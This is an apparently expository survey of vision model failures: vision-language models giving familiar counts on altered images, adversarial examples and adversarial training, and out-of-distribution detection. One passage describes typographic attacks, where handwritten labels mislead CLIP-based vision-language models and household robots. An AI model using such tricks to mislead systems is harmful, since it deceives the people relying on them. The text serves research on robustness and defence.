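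The mean accuracy of 17.05% slightly overstates how well the models do, because it includes the illusions task. That task uses yes/no questions, and half of its images are the well-known originals, so a model that always gave the famous answer would score 50%. Without this task, mean accuracy is 11.4% and the share of familiar answers is 80.1%.

Vo and colleagues also removed the background from the images. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. "Background" has a broad meaning here. In a related experiment with animals, the researchers cropped the picture to the lower half with the legs, which removes much of the animal as well as the scenery. The result is best read as showing that models count better when less of the picture tells them what the subject is. Instructions helped far less. Telling the models to answer only from what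 was visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers added 2.70. (Writing the subject's name into the image lowered accuracy by 4.49 points.)

### Newer models

Newer models have superseded those five. Vo and colleagues later tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Grok-4, which scored 30.72% and 17.71% on VLMBias. GPT-5 gained most on board-game pieces, where it reached 84.72%, but it still counted legs correctly for only 4.76% of the altered animals. Results for 2026 models come from similar tests, not VLMBias itself.

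*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of these studies. It uses 554 pairs of pictures, each made up of an ordinary picture and an altered version that differs only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and recent models with public weights, chose among four possible counts. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, behind the much smaller Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%.

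These scores look far better than those on VLMBias. The multiple-choice format explains little of the difference, since models that had to write the number themselves still averaged 46.8%. But the pictures are different, so the gap isn't evidence of progress between generations of models. On a separate counting task in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 counted correctly in only 15.1% of altered images and gave the familiar count in 84.5%.

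For the main results, Alzahrani and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning (the intermediate text that many models write before they answer). Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. The two proprietary models might gain more from reasoning, but they didn't test this.

Models overlook missing parts more often than extra ones. When the alteration removed something, such as one of a horse's legs, they gave the familiar count 64–67% of the time, against 22–36% when it added something. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object and asked models whether that part was visible. On the original pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the part 98.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 found it 93.2% of the time. After the removal, models often described the part as clearly visible. Even when the researchers supplied the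 output of a simulated perfect detector, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acknowledged the absence in more than three quarters of cases, with a best result of 82.2%. This matters for using such models in inspection, which is often done to find missing parts.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, extended the question from counting to scenes such as a floating piano or a cat larger than a house. People scored 96.04%, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.03%, compared with 86.08% on ordinary scenes. The other models were of similar age or older, so the study adds to the range of known failures but provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

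### Poor counting or prior knowledge?

A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog may have recalled the usual number or miscounted. The perfect scores on unaltered images don't show which happened, because recall gives the right answer there too. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, and models still averaged more than 95% correct on one kind of question about ordinary scenes.

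The pattern of errors is better evidence that models recall the familiar count instead of counting. In the *CounterCount* test, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the familiar count, whereas poor counting alone should spread wrong answers over several numbers. Recognizing the subject in the picture seems to trigger the recall. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

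Vo and colleagues studied a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, made up of a vision network and a language model. A linear classifier that used only the vision network's output could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. It seems that the vision network's output contained the information needed to tell the animals apart, and the later stages failed to use it. But the work on compression traces suggests that if the generator made the five-legged animals by editing ordinary ones, the linear classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg.

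The same experiment also gives some support to the other explanation, because the complete model counted poorly even when there was no familiar number to mislead it. On plain drawings of four or five rectangles, the linear classifier reached 99.42% but the complete model only 65.52%.

Larger models also make ordinary counting errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the share of familiar answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 21. Wrong answers other than the familiar one grew from about 7% to 27%. Cropping can make a picture harder to interpret, which may explain some of these errors, but the rest suggest that models often miscount once they stop relying on recall. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not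 decline in this way, presumably because recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two.

Showing a model worked examples before the question is one way to separate the explanations. This leaves its weights unchanged, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on counting, colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught it the task format, the two gains should have been similar. Smaller models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered images.

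About half of the examples showed altered images, so they also primed the model to expect something unusual. In the counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, so part of its gain may come from replacing one expectation with another. But a warning alone can't easily explain the whole effect, because accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points when Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw.

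Prior knowledge therefore looks like the main cause of these errors when the numbers are small, and weak counting adds to them as the numbers grow. People can make the same mistake when they see an image only briefly. When Vo and colleagues showed participants the altered animals for a fifth of a second, half of the answers were right and about a third gave the usual number of legs. With two seconds of viewing, 93.75% were right.

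## How do adversarial examples exploit the features a classifier uses or ignores?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes too small to notice, so people still see a dog but the network classifies it as an aeroplane with high confidence. Another kind changes the class people see but not the network's output, as when someone redraws a handwritten 3 as a 5 and the network still classifies it as a 3. Both are partial matches, because the features people use indicate one class and the features the classifier uses indicate another.

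### Two formal definitions

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both kinds with the help of a labelling oracle, O. The oracle gives every possible input its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if the input belongs to none of the classes. For handwritten digits it stands for what people would answer, and a picture of a shoe gets ⊥. Let f be the classifier and x an input that it classifies correctly, so that f(x) = O(x). For a chosen limit ε on the size of the change:

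- a sensitivity-based adversarial example is an input x* with f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε
- an invariance-based adversarial example is an input x* with f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ₀ "norm" counts how many pixels changed. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps.

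The first definition assumes that no change within ε alters the true class, so it doesn't require the oracle's label for x*. This is convenient because a computer can check a norm instantly, while nobody can compute O. But if ε is too large, some changes within it do alter the true class, and a classifier can then pass a robustness test by giving wrong answers on those inputs.

### Predictive features that people can't see

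Small changes to an image's pixels can have a large effect together because there are so many of them. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Moving every number by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the direction that favours the wrong class shifts the score difference between two classes by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8. If the difference was 3 in favour of the right class (95% confidence), it becomes −1.8, and the classifier chooses the wrong class with 86% confidence. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

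This doesn't explain why a network would have such weights in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the network has them because they help it classify ordinary images. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature g useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

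A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose that one feature has an average correlation of 0.8 with the label, and a permitted change can lower it by 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation stays positive, so the feature is robust. Another feature has a correlation of 0.3, and a permitted change can lower it by 0.5 to −0.2, which makes the feature point to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call this second kind of feature useful but non-robust, and standard training does not distinguish it from the first.

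To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For each training image, they picked a target class, changed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it as that class. A person sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

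In one version of the experiment, they picked the target class at random, so the visible content of an image carried almost no information about its label. In the other, each class always received the label of the next class in the list. There the visible content predicts the label perfectly in training, but a network that relied on it would misclassify nearly every ordinary test image. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, later repeated both versions. Accuracy on ordinary test images was as follows:

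| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Reduced ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Changed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Changed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The new networks had therefore learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for ordinary photographs.

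The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained by someone else. Both have learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the set with next-class labels, and the types that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original adversarial examples.

Non-robust features may also cause errors on unmodified images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which networks trained to resist small changes do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to misleading non-robust features. Finding such images proves little by itself, because any two networks with different errors will leave some images that only one gets right. The paper's evidence about what causes the errors matters more. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*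 (2026) reports that medical images also contain non-robust features, which look like noise when isolated.

### Does this explain all adversarial examples?

The version with random labels has a weakness, because a small change towards "cat" may add faint but visible cat features that a new network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so some of the learning there can come from robust features alone. After training on the next-class set, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The last row of the table is therefore the stronger evidence, even though its figures are lower.

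Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unmodified images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that this kind of learning doesn't require tiny changes to the images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the information passing from one network to the other consists of useful features, as they had claimed.

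*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports an experiment that supports their reply but also limits their theory. Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network without changing the answers of ten others trained the same way. These examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, while examples made by the standard method fooled the freshly trained one 52.1% of the time. A new network trained on Nakkiran's examples with next-class labels scored 2.5% on the true classes. It should have scored higher if wrong labels from a trained network were enough to pass on that network's knowledge. But the experiment also shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than features of the data.

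Nakkiran found that visible features strongly influenced the classifier even with the standard method. His new network followed the visible content on 40.4% of test images and the hidden features on 23.7%. Ilyas and colleagues had found that hidden features had more influence, so which features dominate seems to depend on how one makes the changes.

Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white images with a little noise and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. A simple rule can tell the two kinds of image apart even after very large changes. But a network trained until it also fit the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

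In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can arise from either quirks or useful non-robust features. They argued that fixing the quirks would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each cause is by comparing the answers of four other networks, trained in the same way, before and after each change. They scaled the difference so that 1 is typical of two ordinary images from the two classes, and a value near 0 means that the change affected only the network under attack. For a standard network, 39.6% of successful examples fell below 0.1 when changes were limited to 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, standard attacks almost always alter features that other networks share. This result applies only to standard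 attacks, since Nakkiran produced examples at the same limit that affected only the network under attack.

Adversarial examples that rely on one network's quirks are also less stable than standard ones. Crawford and colleagues applied the small flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in ordinary training to adversarial images. Standard examples kept their false class 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples made to fool only one network went back to the true class.

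Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features should be called features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took non-robust features from a network trained on labelled data, put them into a new set of images, and trained other kinds of network on that set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it had with natural images. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and uses no labels, reached only 14.1%. With robust features, the two networks reached 88.0% and 86.1% respectively. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. That seems fair, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a shortcut also predicts the label on ordinary data.

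Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a newer explanation based on superposition, in which a layer can represent more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Activating one of those at a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the first feature, while activating all 100 adds 1, as much as if the first feature were fully present.

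Gorton and Lewis showed that small artificial networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only whether this training reduced superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. They argue that superposition is at least one cause of vulnerability and possibly the main one. This explanation and that of Ilyas and colleagues could both be right, because the overlapping features may themselves be useful ones.

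### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the worst permitted changes. Adversarial training replaces the average loss of standard training with a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

For each training image, the inner step searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image. Relying on a feature that a permitted change can reverse raises this loss, so the network learns to depend on that feature less. The inner step can only approximate the maximum loss, which is one reason this training doesn't prove robustness.

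The defence works to a degree, and it costs accuracy on ordinary images. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues report:

| Training | Ordinary images | Changes up to 3/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

The average change needed to alter the features shared between networks rose from 0.013 to 0.051, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A different method, which looks for weights whose loss changes little when the weights change, left this figure at 0.013. However, it cut the share of single-network quirks among successful attacks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, so weaknesses in shared features and single-network quirks respond to different remedies.

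Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network, and standard training on these images produced a fairly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. They found that it had learned new non-robust features from the rebuilt images, so rebuilding the data is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

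RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in its main CIFAR-10 category, which allows changes up to 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed a model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, for which they had reported about 74% accuracy under attack in 2024. The top model therefore failed on about a quarter of these small images after changes that people barely notice. The true failure rate may be higher, because other attacks could succeed where these four fail.

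### Excessive invariance

A network can also fail by not responding to a change that matters. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image network that loses no information, so it can run backwards from its output to the image. The output consists of the logits and a much larger remainder that the classifier ignores. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards.

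The resulting image looked like the one that had supplied the remainder, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the other image. Almost any image content could be combined with any classification. The network had a 29.5% error rate on ordinary images, close to that of common networks of the time. A different method produced the same failure in a standard ResNet152.

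Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the standard classification loss, which does little to make a network use more features once a few predict the label well, a problem similar to gradient starvation. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the information the main network ignores, while training the main network to leave no label information there.

Because these changes have no size limit, an attacker can pass the test easily. Tramèr and colleagues point out that any picture a network already mistakes for an 8 would count as an unlimited change to a real 8. They therefore keep the limit ε, which leads to a conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

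### Why more robustness can mean more errors

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. If a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of x, and ε is larger than ε*(x), it must misclassify at least one input, because an input from another class gets the same label as x. Training for a smaller ε avoids this error, but the classifier can still fail on larger changes that don't affect the class.

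A distance that placed every member of x's class closer to x than any non-member would remove the conflict. Pixel norms lack this property. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and separately added random noise to the original photograph. Both changes had the same ℓ₂ norm, but the noise was imperceptible. Finding a suitable distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because a classifier with such a distance would need only one labelled example per class and could assign each new input to the class of the nearest example.

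Tramèr and colleagues tested the conflict on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At the time, it was the only image task on which networks resisted large changes. A program searched for small changes that would make one digit look like another, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

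One of the tested networks was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of this size. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples but matched people's labels on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction says 60%). It matched people's labels on 12% of the hand-made examples, about as often as guessing would. A classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same, because people changed their labels for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label stays correct however the image changes.

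A limit of 0.4 is extreme. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and at 0.4 the difference between a white stroke and the black background can shrink to 0.2. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03, so adversarially trained photograph classifiers may not be equally affected. Still, Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse on these examples than an undefended network. They also cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, which is below the 32/255 that some defences were meant to withstand.

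Ordinary tests don't reveal this rigidity because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, which creates robust features that predict the class without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 don't destroy it, but it would be a poor sign in handwriting generally. Robust features can therefore be spurious too. Shifting and rotating the training images made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

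### Features of a class without its object

Both formal definitions start from a real member of a class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) instead produced "fooling images", which look like noise or abstract patterns to people but which networks assigned to familiar classes with more than 99% confidence. The oracle would answer ⊥ (no class) for these images. A standard classifier can't give that answer, so any class it outputs is wrong.

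Since softmax depends only on the differences between scores, a few strong features can produce high confidence. A classifier might confidently label an image of yellow and black stripes "school bus", even with no wheels or windows in it. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly show how little of an image the logits can depend on. A separate detector of unfamiliar inputs might reject some fooling images, but the classifier's own confidence doesn't distinguish them from real ones.

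Written words are another feature that can stand in for an object. In the web pictures that CLIP learned from, the text often names what the picture shows, so it became a diagnostic feature. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing, in 2021, how CLIP may classify an object as whatever a handwritten label stuck to it names. Researchers call this a typographic attack. People can see the label but are not misled by it, so the attack needs no limit on the size of the change. Attacks that inject false signals into a physical sensor don't need one either.

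The weakness extends beyond CLIP. According to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), vision-language models built on CLIP's image network are likely to inherit it. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the accuracy of 99 such models fell by 26% on average on the SCAM benchmark, a 2025 collection of real photographs with misleading text. This average gives little information about the best models.

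CLIP's sensitivity to text comes largely from a few components in its later layers, which pass information about the words to the final representation. *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses these components without retraining the network. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports substantial gains in object classification and in how well several leading vision-language models answer questions about images with misleading text. Sometimes the words are relevant, though, as when a robot has to fetch one of two bottles that differ only in their labels.

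## Can a classifier recognise that an input fits its classes only in part?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to identify inputs, such as fooling images, that belong to none of a classifier's classes. A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and treats the input as familiar if the score is at least a threshold λ, and as OOD otherwise. Most detectors compute the score from a trained classifier without changing its weights.

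Researchers usually set λ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The false positive rate at that setting, called FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. The AUROC, which covers all thresholds, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance. A detector with a good AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold used in practice. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which uses ImageNet as the familiar data, one common score has an average AUROC of 0.882 but lets 56.6% of the OOD images pass.

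### Three common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the classifier's ordinary confidence:

S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

The energy score uses the logits z directly:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The third score uses the Mahalanobis distance. Let h be the list of internal features that the network passes to its last layer, μ₍c₎ the average of these features for training images of class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how far they vary together. The score is

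S(x) = −min over c of (h − μ₍c₎)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₍c₎)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures how far the top class's logit exceeds the others. The energy score also reflects the total evidence for the known classes, so adding 5 to every logit raises it by 5 but leaves the MSP unchanged. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average, relative to their normal variation. If features vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10.

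Suppose a cat-dog classifier has a single logit, positive for cats, that depends only on ear shape. A traffic cone's pointed tip produces a logit of 4, so the classifier reports "cat" with a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. The cone has no fur, whiskers or legs, but training didn't require the classifier to use those features, because ear shape was enough to tell cats from dogs. The energy score also fails to distinguish the cone from a cat with equally pointed ears. If we write the same classifier with two logits, 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", both inputs have an energy score of 2.02.

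The Mahalanobis score might catch the cone if the network also represented features that cats and dogs share. Suppose h includes a measure of fur that averages 5 for both cats and dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the cone scores 0. The cone's squared distance from the average cat is then at least 25, while a typical cat's is about 2. But fur doesn't separate cats from dogs, so training does little to make the network represent it.

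### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem has no simple fix. A detector's user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based scores instead measure whether the network's representation of the input is unusual, and logit-based scores measure whether its prediction among the known labels is uncertain. The answers to these questions often agree, but training does not ensure that they do.

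Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score, used to detect unfamiliar inputs, reached an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

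Logits can also make a familiar picture look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared such photographs with images from unfamiliar classes, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures got such high confidence that these scores did about as well as chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

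For the feature-based scores, the researchers separated two sources of error using an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. Ordinary detectors can't be trained this way because the OOD images are unknown in advance. The researchers attributed the oracle's remaining error on new images to indistinguishable features, meaning that the network had not represented the difference between familiar and OOD images. They then gave the Mahalanobis score less help, using the OOD images only to choose which directions in the feature space to keep. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The gain measures the harm from irrelevant features, which add variation to the distance without helping to identify the OOD images.

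A developer can't discard the irrelevant features beforehand, because which ones matter depends on the out-of-distribution data. For one network, using the 32 directions that best separated ImageNet from a collection of unfamiliar objects worsened detection of textures, and of plants and animals from another collection.

The oracle is linear, so a more flexible detector could in principle find differences it misses. The researchers call its remaining error "irreducible", which is therefore too strong. The oracle can also use incidental differences between two image collections, such as the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied, and a user may not want a detector to react to those. The large gap between the detectors and the oracle is good evidence that the detectors leave information unused, but some of that information may have nothing to do with unfamiliar classes.

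Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a detector that measures how a network's features shift when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings, a linear reader trained with out-of-distribution (OOD) labels had AUROCs of 0.87–1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The study also found an error in a benchmark of scanned documents. The detector scored 0.326 on it, well below chance, because the training data included memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After the memos were removed and the network was retrained, the detector scored 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of image collections found no sign that this error is widespread.

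Li, Lu and colleagues show that a high score doesn't guarantee a familiar input, but the scores can still be useful. Ideally, a detector shouldn't reject every unfamiliar input. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a duck on a lawn and a lake without a bird are both unusual. The classifier should ideally label the duck correctly because it still belongs to a known class, while the detector should reject the empty lake.

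### Inputs with the background but not the bird

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the empty lake a spurious OOD input, because it has the spurious feature of a known class without the core feature. They contrast it with inputs that have neither, such as a photograph of a house number. They trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds and then tested it on land and water scenes without birds and on three collections of unrelated images. With 70% of the birds on a matching background, the results were:

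| Score | FPR95, scenes without birds | AUROC | FPR95, unrelated images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7% | 0.792 | 47.5% | 0.923 |
| Energy | 74.2% | 0.810 | 37.4% | 0.925 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.827 | 0.8% | 0.995 |

The Mahalanobis score rejected almost all unrelated images but accepted more than two thirds of the empty scenes. Testing it only on unrelated images would have made the problem look solved. A hair-colour classifier trained on photographs in which most grey-haired people were men showed the same weakness. On average, it classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, although they had no hair colour to classify.

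Raising the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 90% also raised the energy score's FPR95, from 59.9% to 74.4% for empty scenes and from 15.3% to 43.9% for house numbers. The increase for empty scenes is uncertain, because results varied by about 12 points between the four training runs. Even at 50%, where the background carries no information about the bird, the score still accepted most empty scenes, so the correlation can't be the only cause. Every training image contains a land or water scene, so an empty scene resembles the training data in most of its pixels.

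Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be confident about such inputs even if it uses only relations that stay the same across all its training environments. Some combination of background features may happen to have a stable relation to the label, particularly when there are few environments and many background features. If s is the strength of that combination and the two classes are equally common, an input without any core feature gets the probability

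p = 1/(1 + exp(−2βs))

where β is a positive constant. With β = 1, a strength of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. The theorem proves that such inputs exist, not that they are common, and it concerns confidence. A distance-based score could still reject an input whose background features were stronger than any in training.

### Separate prototypes for unusual members

A detector has to reject an empty lake without also rejecting a duck on a lawn. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a method called SPROD for this. It uses a pretrained network without retraining it and needs class labels but no labels for the backgrounds. It works in three stages:

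1. Scale each training image's feature list to length 1 and average the lists for each class. The average is the class's prototype.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest prototype. Within each class, form separate prototypes from the correctly assigned images and from those assigned to each wrong class.
3. Reassign each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recompute the averages.

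An input's out-of-distribution (OOD) score is its distance to the nearest prototype. The method assumes that misclassified images share a spurious feature with the class they are wrongly assigned to, such as the land background that a duck on a lawn shares with landbirds.

A simplified example, which leaves out the scaling, shows why this helps. Suppose there are two features. The first is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird, and the second is 2 for water and −2 for land. If 90% of birds match their background, the initial prototypes are (1, 1.6) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.6) for landbirds. An empty lake at (0, 2) is 1.08 from its nearest prototype, while a duck on a lawn at (1, −2) is 2.04 from its nearest, so the lake is treated as more familiar than the duck. The duck is also closer to the landbird prototype than to the waterbird one, so the second stage gives such ducks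 a separate prototype. Their distance then falls to 0 while the empty lake's is 1, and a threshold between the two accepts the ducks and rejects the lake.

The researchers used a ResNet-50 to compare the method with 11 others on five collections of spurious out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The k-nearest-neighbours method scores an image by its distance to similar training images. These are the AUROCs of the most relevant methods.

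| OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes without birds | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| Bald men | 0.460 | 0.454 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| City or country scenes without the car | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| Unfamiliar animals on familiar backgrounds | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet cues without the object | 0.831 | 0.806 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |
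| Mean | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.722 | 0.803 | 0.850 |

The last collection contains real photographs of things such as bird feeders and graffiti, which ImageNet classifiers mistake for particular classes. SPROD has the highest AUROC in every row, but its FPR95 is 49.1% on average and 93.7% for bald men. SPROD barely improves on nearest neighbours for scenes without birds, so its success there comes mostly from the pretrained features and from using distances. Retraining the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, which may explain much of the difference from the results of Ming and colleagues.

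Zohrabi and colleagues also converted SPROD's distances into softmax probabilities while keeping its prototypes. Detection got substantially worse, especially with only two classes. An image can be far from both classes but much closer to one than to the other, which gives it a high softmax probability for the closer class.

### Training on outliers

If a classifier is overconfident because it has seen only its own classes, it can be trained on other images as well. Outlier exposure does this by adding a term to the training loss that penalises uneven class probabilities on a set of outlier images. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this improved detection for most unfamiliar classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on unusual members of the known classes, namely altered images and images from different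 sources.

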